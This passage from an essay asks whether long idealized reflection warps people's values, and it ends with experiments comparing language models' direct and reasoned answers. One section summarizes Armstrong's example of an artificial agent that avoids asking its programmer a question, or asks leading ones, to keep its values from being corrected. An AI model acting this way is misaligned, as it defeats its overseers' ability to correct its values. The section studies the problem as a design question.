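Some conditions weaken or reverse the effect. Gladding describes an experiment by Tesser (1976) in which people's opinions of paintings became more extreme when the paintings were out of the room than when they were in view. Even with the paintings in view, people's opinions moved more than those of distracted people. A perfect memory of a painting might serve an idealized thinker as well as the painting itself, but someone thinking about justice has nothing comparable to look at.

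Examining where an opinion comes from can also make it less extreme. People asked to explain their fear of public speaking were less afraid when they gave a short speech than people who had only thought about speaking. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (2005), a doctoral dissertation, summarizes the literature as suggesting that merely thinking should make opinions more extreme, while analysing one's reasons should make them less so. If that is right, analysing reasons, which misled the women choosing posters, might protect people against this other harm.

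The students' results suggest that knowing more at the start is a third restraint. CEV's "knew more" condition might therefore make opinions shift more slowly, at least on matters where the facts leave few gaps to fill.

Forgetting may also help. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, report that the effect reverses when people have too much time to think. Their experiments trace the reversal to how hard people then find it to retrieve their thoughts, and to how confident they are in them. A person who struggles to remember her arguments may wonder whether they were any good. With perfect recall she would lose this reason for doubt, much as a thinker who never tires loses a signal to stop.

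### Skin cream and gun control

The best-known evidence that ability can serve a motive comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 Americans, meaning their skill with numbers, and gave each a small table of invented results to interpret. For some the table described a trial of a skin cream for rashes. For others the same numbers described cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. One version, as Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, describe it, looked like this, apart from the percentages:

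| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The largest number is 223, so a hasty reader concludes that the ban increased crime. The correct method is to compare the two shares, which shows that crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with a ban. Other participants saw the column labels swapped, so the correct answer was that crime had increased.

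More numerate people were more likely to answer the skin cream problem correctly, but on gun control, numeracy helped only when the correct answer suited a person's politics. The political gap was therefore widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people use their skill selectively. A numerate conservative who sees 223 may accept the hasty conclusion because he likes it, while an equally numerate liberal keeps looking until she finds the mistake.

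Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that found the same pattern in Australia, six studies that did not find it, and three with mixed results. They class the preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) as mixed, so it is weaker evidence against the finding than a plain failure would be. Members of the original team had responded to such results by arguing that small convenience samples don't represent ordinary Americans.

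To answer that objection, Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 people, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They kept the numbers from the original table and spread the participants over five topics, including gun control, health care and taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5), but numeracy helped about equally whether or not it did. On gun control alone, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

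*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,114 people on questions such as the effect of masks and lockdowns and found no significant political gap. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 people recruited online and found no sign that numeracy increased the effect of party and ideology, but they did find that it increased the effect of what people already believed about gun control. They had registered their plan only after analysing data from 429 participants, which gives less protection against choosing a favourable analysis. Stagnaro and colleagues also looked for evidence that numeracy increased the effect of prior belief and didn't find it.

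Prior beliefs offer a more innocent explanation of the political gap. Someone with good grounds for thinking that bans reduce crime is entitled to doubt a surprising study. But the question was what the study showed, and doubting the study doesn't change which share is larger. The gap also fell only to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues took prior beliefs into account.

So people seem to read evidence better when they like what it shows, on some topics. The claim that more able people are more biased has much less support. Support for an older result has also weakened. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study for it and one against it, and both groups said their views had become more extreme. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out that the researchers only asked people how much they thought they had changed. Later studies that measured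 opinions before and after did not find this shift, and if anything opinions became slightly milder.

### How a small bias adds up

A gap of 9.3 points sounds modest, but errors that all lean the same way do not cancel out. Suppose a woman reads tables that suit her correctly with probability *a*, and tables that don't with probability *a* − *g*. If half of a large pile of tables really support her side, the share that seem to her to support it is

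½*a* + ½[1 − (*a* − *g*)] = (1 + *g*)/2.

Her accuracy *a* cancels out, so the result depends only on the gap *g*. With a gap of 0.093, she sees evenly balanced evidence as 54.65% in her favour. The next table compares this case with one in which only 40% of the evidence supports her.

| Correct on tables that suit her | Correct on the others | Seem to support her when 50% do | Seem to support her when 40% do |
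|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50.7% | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 80.7% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 40% |

With more time, she can read more tables. In the first row, where the evidence is balanced, the chance that most of the tables seem to support her side is about 80% after she has read 100 and more than 99% after 1,000. She seems to have more reason to be confident, even though her bias in reading each table hasn't changed.

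She does better with more ability. At 90% accuracy she still gets the balanced pile wrong, but she now sees that the other pile is against her. At 100% there can be no gap, because she reads everything correctly whether she likes it or not. Help with the task can also substitute for ability. When Yu and Opfer showed people the same data as shaded lines instead of a table, accuracy was 75% higher, whichever side the data favoured. Part of what looks like bad political reasoning is therefore difficulty with fractions, which idealization could remove.

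Moral arguments are less like the third row, where a person who compares the two shares correctly has to accept that 75 is less than 84. She can nearly always think of another objection to a moral argument she dislikes. A motive can affect what she examines, how hard she looks for objections and when she stops. None of this comes from a shortage of memory, energy or time, so adding more of them would not change the motive. If the result from Kahan and colleagues holds after all, *g* increases with ability and a cleverer thinker also produces better rationalizations. If Stagnaro and colleagues are right, ability makes people more accurate without making them more biased, but it doesn't make them impartial either. Both studies compared people who already differed in numeracy, so neither shows what would happen if one person became cleverer.

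Motivated drift is therefore a structural feature, because it would persist even without the limit. Removing it requires changing what the thinker wants.

### Fred, Steve and the order of changes

CEV's condition that people be more as they wished they were is meant to address this problem, and it allows the AI to reduce the hatred behind Fred's plan to murder Steve. Yudkowsky argues that this would carry out Fred's wishes rather than replace them. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that no such beings exist. Another clause limits the extrapolation to desires that Fred would want it to use. The AI determines which desires those are before it works out what Fred's improved self would choose.

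If the thinking is going to last a thousand years, it matters a great deal whether the AI deals with Fred's hatred before or after it. Suppose Fred does all the thinking with his hatred intact. He starts out believing that hatred never justifies killing. After a few decades he decides that the rule doesn't apply to people who hurt others, and later that it is a superstition left over from his upbringing. By the end he may no longer wish to be free of the hatred, and if the AI waits until then to ask whether to include it, he will say yes. If the AI turns the hatred down first, he gives up the plan at once and spends the thousand years on something else.

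Removing motives first has its own problem, because someone has to identify them using the judgment that the long thinking was supposed to improve. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI considers how Fred's wish would develop over years as well as what he wants today. An extrapolation could alternate between the two steps. The person would reflect briefly to find out which motives they disown, the extrapolation would correct for those, and the person would then reflect for longer. The early periods would have to be short enough that an uncorrected motive could do little damage. But the first correction would still rest on very little reflection, and everything after it would depend on which motives it left in place.

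Fred is also an easy case because he has a clear moral belief and a clear wish about the kind of person he wants to be, and his hatred conflicts with both. A harder case is a woman whose family taught her that ambition is selfish. She is ambitious and wishes she weren't. An extrapolation that follows her wish would remove the ambition, and she might then think for a thousand years without having a motive to question what her family taught her. Her wish to be different may be the distortion. Following people's wishes about who they want to be works only if those wishes are sounder than the motives they would remove.

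A motive that distorts someone's reasoning can also draw his attention to something real. Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's talk of Steve hurting others is a rationalization. But if Steve really does hurt people, Fred may be the only one who has noticed, and he may have noticed because he hates Steve. Turning down the hatred should then leave the observation intact, so that a calmer Fred could report Steve to someone instead of killing him.

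Yudkowsky doesn't think an ordinary friend should decide what Fred really wants. Between people, he writes, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because we are unreliable at working out what others really want and too fond of interfering. He allows the AI to go further. He classes Fred's repudiation of the murder as a medium-distance volition, which Fred might accept only after long education and argument, so the AI could override his present objections. As a safeguard, the AI must reject the hatred by Fred's standards, not its own. Yet Yudkowsky also accepts that the programmers choose the starting definition, and that reasonable definitions may lead to different end points, each stable by its own standard. A programmer who counts family loyalty as a bias and one who counts it as a value could each get a result that endorses their initial choice.

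### An agent that avoids a question

Self-deception might seem to be a human weakness that a perfectly rational thinker would escape. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that rationality in the sense of maximizing expected utility is not enough. His agents are artificial ones that are still learning what to value. Such an agent rates an action *a* by

Σ *P*(*w* | *a*) Σ *u*(*w*) *P*(*u* is correct | *w*).

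The first sum covers the possible worlds *w*, and the second covers the possible utility functions *u*. Which utility function is "correct" depends on what the agent was built to treat as evidence, such as a programmer's answer to a question.

In Armstrong's deliberately absurd example, the agent gives a 50% chance to the view that only cakes have value and a 50% chance to the view that only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a programmer first which view is right. Suppose it has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will then value only cakes and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays divided, causes three deaths and expects

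0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

So the agent doesn't ask, even though it could do so without giving anything up. Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, doesn't apply here because it requires fixed utilities. If the agent could have made three cakes or caused only one death, it would have been eager to ask, even if it had to give something up to do so. Armstrong lists subtler ways an agent could influence what it learns, such as asking leading questions or choosing a moment when the person answering is tired.

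The behaviour depends on a particular assumption, which is that the agent can predict the direction in which an action will change its values while its present values take no account of the prediction. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" could value cakes already, and then it would gain nothing by avoiding the question. Armstrong turns this into a requirement he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function *u*, action *a* and fact *h*,

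E[*P*(*u* is correct | *h*, *a*)] = *P*(*u* is correct | *h*).

In words, given any fact, no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to assign to a set of values. Answers can still change its values a great deal, but it can't expect them to do so in one direction. Without the clause about facts, an agent could avoid mixed messages. If it expects to hear that the right option is whichever is harder to produce, it doesn't know whether that means cakes or deaths, but it knows it will produce less.

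Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this requirement, or whether the requirement is too strong to be useful. His second proposal is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from *u* to *v*, the programmers' rule adds a constant that cancels any expected gain or loss from the change:

new utility = *v* − E(*v* if the change happens) + E(*u* if it doesn't) + past constants.

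The agent pursues only *u* until the change and only *v* afterwards, and it gains nothing by hurrying or blocking the change. But before the change, it will sacrifice any amount of *v* for a tiny gain in *u*. The agent is indifferent only to the kinds of change that its programmers have told it to accept, so they still have to decide which kinds are legitimate, just as CEV's designers have to decide how the extrapolation starts.

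If the person in an extrapolation chooses which arguments to consider and whom to talk to, he can steer his own reflection in the same way. Fred may suspect that an evening with Steve's family would end his hatred, and so never arrange one. An AI running the extrapolation could prevent this by choosing the arguments and meetings itself, but then the AI would be steering Fred's reflection.

It could also use Armstrong's requirement as a check, by looking for predictable changes of mind. Tesser's participants would fail this check, because their first ratings predicted which way thinking would move them. However, the check doesn't determine how to respond to such a change. A woman who has broken a promise may foresee that another year of thought will make her more lenient about promises. She could become lenient now, or she could stop trusting the arguments she would find in that year. Either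 would make her consistent, but to choose she would have to know whether those arguments are good.

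## Judgments that shift with more reflection

Judgments can shift even when the thinker has no stake in the conclusion, because the answer depends on which considerations come to mind or in what order. This is value instability, a change in a person's values or preferences caused by the course of deliberation and not by new facts. If two simulations of the same person could each think for a thousand years and end up with different values by accident, an AI would need a reason to act on one result over the other.

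### Rating the same things twice

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, asked people to rate the same things twice in one session. In the first experiment, 32 students rated the attractiveness of 12 Chinese characters, then rated a second set of 12 about 50 minutes later. Eight characters appeared in both sets, and the rest were included to make earlier ratings harder to remember. The researchers told half the students to think hard about each character and find clear reasons for liking or disliking it, and told the others to go by their first impression.

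The students marked their ratings on a line without numbers, which the researchers scored from −25 to 25. Inconsistency was the average distance between a student's two ratings of the same character. Three more experiments used the same method with other things to rate.

| What the students rated | Students | Inconsistency after deliberation | Inconsistency after first impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
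| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jelly beans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
| Apartments with three features | the same 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

In the jelly bean experiment, a third group received no instructions about how to judge and scored 3.44, close to the first-impression group. So deliberation seems to have made people less consistent than they would normally be. It had no such effect on judgments of the apartments with only three features.

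In a fifth experiment, all 93 students deliberated about Chinese characters. Inconsistency was 5.61 for those who considered only symmetry, 6.83 for those given the usual instructions, and 7.25 for those who considered five features. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took, so inconsistency here depended on how much the students tried to weigh up rather than how long they thought.

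Nordgren and Dijksterhuis suggest that people who deliberate weigh the features of what they are judging differently each time. They cite a study of faces by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in which people who thought about their reasons gave less consistent weight to features such as the shape of the nose. In Kellogg Insight (2010), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, Nordgren advises house-hunters to narrow their options by criteria such as location and price and then trust their first impressions.

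A consistent judgment can still be a bad one, so Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also tested how good people's judgments were, taking half of the paintings from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. People who deliberated were less consistent but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

The evidence is fragile, however. The main results of the five experiments had *p* values between about 0.03 and 0.05. If an experiment's true effect is just large enough to give *p* = 0.05 on average, it reaches significance only about half the time, so five significant results in a row would be surprising. A large replication might well find a smaller effect. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five experiments in which people chose between pairs of products, and those who relied more on their emotional reactions had more consistent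 preferences. This supports the general idea but doesn't repeat the rating task.

The deliberation was also very short. In the first experiment, students who deliberated spent an average of 4.6 seconds on each character in the first round, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others.

### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Moral judgments matter more to CEV than judgments about jelly beans, and some people have spent years reflecting on moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

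Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem in random order. One was Switch, in which someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

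Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of Push and Drop changed less. The order therefore affected how many people rated both actions the same:

| Pair of cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Philosophers were about as sensitive to order as everyone else. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller among the other philosophers, though that difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem were no less affected.

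Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect before answering. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds, and the instructions encouraged them to think of arguments against their first reaction and of other versions of the case. They typically took 98 seconds over the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants. Reflection changed their judgments, since 39% of them rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't detectably reduce the effect of the order of the cases, though the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small reduction.

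The wording of a choice mattered too. In one example, a disease will kill 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same options described how many would die. Reflection made no detectable difference here either.

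### Whether order should matter

These results count against the philosophers only if the order of the cases should make no difference. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that this principle is ambiguous. They distinguish judgments people make while going through the cases from judgments they make after seeing all of them. Someone who has just thought about Push may notice something that also applies to Switch, and it isn't irrational to judge Switch differently as a result. A principle that ruled out every influence of order would also imply that deliberation, memory, testimony and perception are unreliable. By contrast, Mihailov (2023) describes the shift as an acceptable action becoming unacceptable although none of its relevant features has changed.

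Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated each case before seeing the next, so any effect of order on those ratings could reflect learning. But after both cases, the researchers also asked whether using one person's death to save others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. By then everyone had seen the same kinds of case, so any remaining effect of order would be harder to explain as learning. Philosophers who had seen Switch first said that using a death was worse 59% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. An earlier study by the same researchers had found a gap of 16 percentage points. Too few of the new participants were in comparable conditions to show that the earlier result was wrong, but the lasting effect of order is less certain than its effect on the next judgment.

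The effect of wording is harder to explain as learning, because it appeared in people's first choice of this kind. One suggestion is that "200 people will be saved" naturally means at least 200, which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this wording should then have had the same influence on people's second choice, but it had less.

Rini argued in 2015 that an earlier study of this kind was flawed because philosophers already know these cases and may recall their old opinions. Buckwalter (2018), in *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, replies that Rini gives no evidence for the assumptions behind this objection. If philosophers with stable opinions had been recalling old opinions, the order of the cases should have affected them less than it did.

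### When thinking costs almost nothing

Limpert (2025), in *Introspection*, presents a mathematical model of why someone might give one opinion about prison reform on Tuesday and another on Thursday. In the model, a person has a true opinion *θ*, such as her preferred tax rate, but doesn't know what it is. Before thinking, she expects it to be around *μ*, with variance *σ*₀². When she thinks, she remembers conversations and articles, some favouring higher taxes and some lower. Each moment of thought gives her a signal of *θ* plus random noise, whose size is *σ*. After thinking for a time *τ*, her remaining uncertainty is

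*σ*₀²*σ*² / (*σ*² + *τσ*₀²).

Thinking costs *c* per unit of time, and reporting the wrong opinion costs the square of the error. She stops when more thought is no longer worth its cost, which happens at

*τ*\* = *σ*/√*c* − *σ*²/*σ*₀².

If this is negative, she doesn't think at all. When she stops depends on the cost and on how uncertain she is, not on what she has found so far. (In another version, she only has to decide whether she wants higher or lower taxes, and she keeps thinking if her thoughts are evenly balanced.) Finally, she reports a weighted average of *μ* and what her thoughts suggested, giving less weight to *μ* the longer she has thought.

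Limpert has her go through this twice, with independent noise and no memory of the first time, and measures instability by the variance of the difference between her two reports. He concludes that opinions become less stable when thinking takes less effort, because a person who thinks for longer collects a total signal that varies more. In his formula, the variance rises toward 2*σ*² as *c* approaches zero. If this were right, it would be a serious problem for CEV, since thinking takes an idealized person almost no effort.

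But the formula doesn't follow from the rest of the model. When she stops, her expected squared error is *σ*√*c*, which approaches zero as thinking becomes free. Both reports are then very close to *θ*, so they can't be far from each other. The total signal does vary more after a longer time, but she also gives each part of it less weight. Working from Limpert's own stopping time and report, the variance of the difference is

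2*cτ*\* = 2(*σ*√*c* − *cσ*²/*σ*₀²).

The table shows what happens when *σ* and *σ*₀ are both 1.

| Cost of thinking *c* | Time spent thinking | Remaining uncertainty | Instability, by Limpert's formula | Instability, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
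| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.02 |

As thinking takes less effort, instability rises until thought has removed half the original uncertainty, then falls to zero. A person who doesn't think at all is completely stable because she reports *μ* both times. A little thought makes her more accurate but less consistent, and a lot of thought makes her both accurate and consistent.

This could partly explain why Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's students became less consistent, since a few seconds of thought may have put them on the rising part of the curve. But under the model, their accuracy should also have improved, and with the paintings it didn't. Limpert predicts that tired people, for whom thinking takes more effort, will have more stable opinions. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues reported the opposite after demanding mental work. The recalculated formula is consistent with either result, depending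 on which side of the peak a person starts from.

The corrected model is reassuring for an idealized thinker, but it assumes that *θ* exists and stays the same while she thinks about it. It also assumes that the noise at each moment is independent of earlier noise, which leaves out lasting biases, such as remembering articles against taxes more easily than articles for them.

### Discovering values or making them

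If people have stable values and their judgments reflect those values with some noise, the instability of their judgments can be removed. Averaging independent judgments reduces the noise, and someone who remembers her earlier thinking can build on it. Extra subjective time then reduces the harm from instability, but not the harms from forgetting or motivated drift.

Psychologists also describe preferences as partly constructed, meaning that people form them partly while deliberating. In that case there may be no fixed *θ* to find, and long reflection would behave differently, as Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows. Suppose a woman has no settled view about how much loyalty matters compared with honesty. An urn starts with one red ball for loyalty and one white ball for honesty. Each time she reflects, she draws a ball at random and thinks of a case where that value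 matters. She then puts the ball back with another of the same colour, because thinking of a value makes it more likely to come to mind again. The share of red balls is the weight she gives to loyalty.

After a thousand draws, one more ball changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so she would feel that her view had settled. But if she started again with the same two balls, she would probably settle on a different view. Every possible final share is about equally likely, so two long runs differ by about 33 percentage points on average, and more draws would not bring them closer together.

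The remedies for noise don't help her. Her memory can't correct for chance in the early draws, because it consists of the balls she has added. Averaging many runs would give a weight of about one half, but that only reflects the two balls she started with. Armstrong's check for predictable changes of mind wouldn't detect a problem either, because at every step her expected share after the next draw equals her current share.

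Real people don't choose their thoughts by lottery, and a good argument can overturn a view they have held for years. To test which account is closer to the truth, one would have to compare separate runs of the same person's reflection as they got longer. The runs should converge if people discover their values, and some differences should remain if they construct them. No experiment has let the same person reflect for years, forget everything and start again. The philosophers with stable opinions are weak evidence that years of reflection settle less than people think. The answer may also vary from one value to another. A person's dislike of pain, for example, is probably less affected by chance than the weight she gives to loyalty.

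### Different idealized versions of one person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that idealized versions of the same person may diverge, and that there may be no fact about which one is right. He was examining the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever they would value after some process of idealization. He contrasted people with an imaginary machine whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. Engineers could make that machine smarter and check that the goal stayed the same. A person's values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and conflicting feelings, so there is no single place to check.

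Carlsmith points out that the result of reflection may depend on the order in which the person reads books, meets people and has experiences. Even if different versions of the person knew all the facts, they could still disagree about how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition, or about which of two conflicting desires to give up.

Carlsmith doubts that anything determines which way of reflecting is best, so we may not be able to settle this by choosing the best one. Facts about the world don't determine how much weight simplicity should have in ethics. The person's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict, or depend on the weather or what the person ate for breakfast, and relying on them would leave any mistakes in them uncorrected. The idealized person's opinions can't determine the best way either, because we would have to choose a way to reflect before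 we could identify that person, and someone warped by a process may approve of it.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a version of him with a galaxy-sized brain wants to create vast patterns of reflected light. It can't explain to anyone with an ordinary brain why the patterns matter, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether the being has understood something or gone astray, and suggests that there may be no answer.

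Carlsmith also allows that the versions might converge, or agree on enough to be useful. For example, very few versions of anyone would want to devote their resources to eating bricks. Partial agreement suits CEV, which acts only where extrapolated wishes agree. If an AI applied the same rule to several runs of one person, it could act on the values they all share without settling how to balance loyalty and honesty. Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealized selves as advisers and decide for themselves which to trust. He regards this decision as partly creating one's values rather than discovering them.

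### Telling learning from drift

Some changes under reflection are improvements, so two versions of a person may differ simply because one has learned more. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends idealization along these lines against the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch compares idealizing a person to charging a watch's battery. Charging the battery makes sense because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, charging the battery would be pointless. Enoch argues that idealizing people's desires is equally pointless if those desires determine what is good for them.

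Sobel replies that people can still be right or wrong about what each option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet love it once she tries it. A person who wants to marry her high school sweetheart may be imagining a happy marriage that the two of them could never have. Sobel argues that such a desire isn't really for the option as it is. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, in which she cleans her palate between flavours and tastes them in varying orders. The testers can see that these precautions improve the test without knowing the answer in advance.

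This suggests that a change of preference is learning if it comes from a more accurate understanding of the options and the person would make the same change on reaching that understanding by another route. Otherwise it is drift. To apply this test, one has to state what the person now understands without relying on her new values, then give other runs the same information in a different order. Suppose a woman stops wanting a job when she learns that it involves constant travel. If she would do so no matter when she found out, the change is learning. The woman with the urn fails the test because she has found out nothing new and other runs end with different preferences. For the trolley cases, researchers could let everyone rate both cases again after seeing them. If the two groups then agreed, the original shift would look more like learning.

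The criterion's weakness is that experiences change the person who has them. In Sobel's example, someone who has kissed many people can't find out what another first kiss would be like, so no order of experiences would give her an accurate impression of them all. She can clean her palate before tasting another ice cream, but she can't remove the effects of one career or marriage before trying another. An AI could give each experience to a different copy of her, but the copies would have to describe their experiences to one another, and someone would have to compare lives she hadn't lived.

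The criterion also doesn't help when two versions understand all the options equally well and still disagree about simplicity and intuition, which is where Carlsmith's problem is most serious. And a change may meet the criterion even though the person would have rejected it in advance. Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces bliss so intense that its users come to see time in it as the highest good. They know exactly what the machine is like, and they may reach the same conclusion in whatever order they try things, so their change of mind counts as learning by this criterion. Someone who cares more about her friends than about pleasure might call it an addiction and refuse to enter the machine.

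## Language models as reasoners without fatigue or human memory limits

Researchers can't give a person perfect recall and endless energy to test whether long thought still harms her judgment, but they can run a partial version of that test on language models. A language model is a program that predicts text. It can answer a question directly or first write out its reasoning in a chain of thought, as reasoning models do by default. Such a model doesn't tire, and it can look back at every detail of the question while it works. It still shares some human limits, though, because it reasons in words and learned to reason from human writing.

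### Six tasks from psychology

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Liu and colleagues chose six tasks on which thinking makes people do worse. They tested leading 2024 models on adapted versions of these tasks, with and without a chain of thought. Newer systems have since replaced those models, so the scores in the table are useful for their pattern but don't measure what AI can do now.

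| Task | Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | GPT-4o (direct), o1-preview (reasoning) | 94.0% | 57.7% |
| Recognizing a face | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning a rule with exceptions | GPT-4o | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging how water tilts in a glass | GPT-4o | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing an apartment (easiest sets) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 95% |

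Reasoning clearly hurt performance in the first three tasks. In the grammar task, hidden rules determine which letters can follow which. The model saw 15 strings that obeyed the rules and judged whether a new string did too. Guessing would be right half the time. The figures in the table come from two models because o1-preview can't answer without reasoning. But GPT-4o's accuracy also fell when it reasoned, from 87.5% to 64.4% on the full set of problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

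In the face task, each model saw a picture of a person and had to pick the same person out of five new pictures that all fit the same verbal description. All six models scored lower when they reasoned before answering, though one model's drop could be due to chance.

In the third task, GPT-4o had to learn the labels of ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it soon matched plates to labels. But when it reasoned first, it still got only about eight vehicles right after 15 rounds, the same number it would get by relying on that one feature.

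The other three tasks gave mixed results. Reasoning helped GPT-4o greatly with logical inconsistencies, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus mostly did slightly worse with it. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original experiment had no training in logic, whereas the models had read a great deal about it. On the water task, reasoning made no significant difference to any model. Without reasoning, the models scored between 35% and 42%, and random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so they had little ability that reasoning could impair.

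In the apartment task, each model had all the statements available, more than six times as many as Dijksterhuis's students saw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on the hardest sets too, from 50% to 62%. GPT-4o improved only on the easiest sets, and Llama 3.1 70B got much worse, mostly because it often failed to give an answer.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether randomly chosen tasks would have shown as much harm. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers with chains of thought, and no sample had as large an average drop in performance as their six tasks. Knowing where thinking harms people's performance therefore helps predict where it harms models' performance, even though the prediction failed for half the tasks.

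### From results to causes

Liu and colleagues infer that a harm found in both people and models probably comes from the task or from a mechanism the two share, while a harm found only in people comes from human strategies or limits. By that reasoning, the apartment result supports treating forgetting as a removable limit. In their written reasoning, the models added up the importance of each feature, as a person can do with a list. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes a similar process in seven models that had to weigh evidence scattered through a long series of letters. Direct answers got worse as the series grew, and the chains of thought seemed to keep explicit running counts. A chain of thought apparently works like the notes that helped people choose cars.

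This use of the apartment result has two problems. First, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, adapting the task may have removed the effect. They suggest that a model might choose badly if it had to retrieve the features from a separate memory. Testing one model with and without that retrieval step would be cleaner than comparing models with people, because only the access to memory would differ. Second, deliberation may never have harmed people's choice of apartment, as the large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggests. If so, the absence of harm in models doesn't identify a cause.

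A harm that persists in models is not necessarily structural either, because models share the verbal bottleneck with people. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), models trained to draw fictional people from their names drew accurate portraits, but did little better than guessing when asked for the same person's hair or eye colour in words. The information was in the models but didn't reach the text. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites work on models that reason through internal numerical states without producing any words. Giving such a model the face task would show whether the harm disappears when the reasoning isn't verbal.

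For the grammar task, *The Curse of CoT* (2025) proposes a two-part mechanism, based on similar experiments in which models learn patterns from examples. The model is bad at stating the pattern explicitly, so its reasoning introduces errors. The reasoning also puts a long stretch of text between the examples and the answer, which weakens the model's unstated sense of the pattern. This second problem is a limit of how models process text, and it qualifies the claim that they have no memory problems, because a model can look back at a detail and still give it too little weight. Longer reasoning didn't help, since even models that revised their hypotheses at length did no better than ordinary models answering directly.

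*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the eventual decline in accuracy during long reasoning to limited attention capacity, which a better design might enlarge. It also discusses a rival explanation, that errors accumulate from step to step, like the 1% risk of going wrong with each new moral argument. More capacity would slow that accumulation but not stop it.

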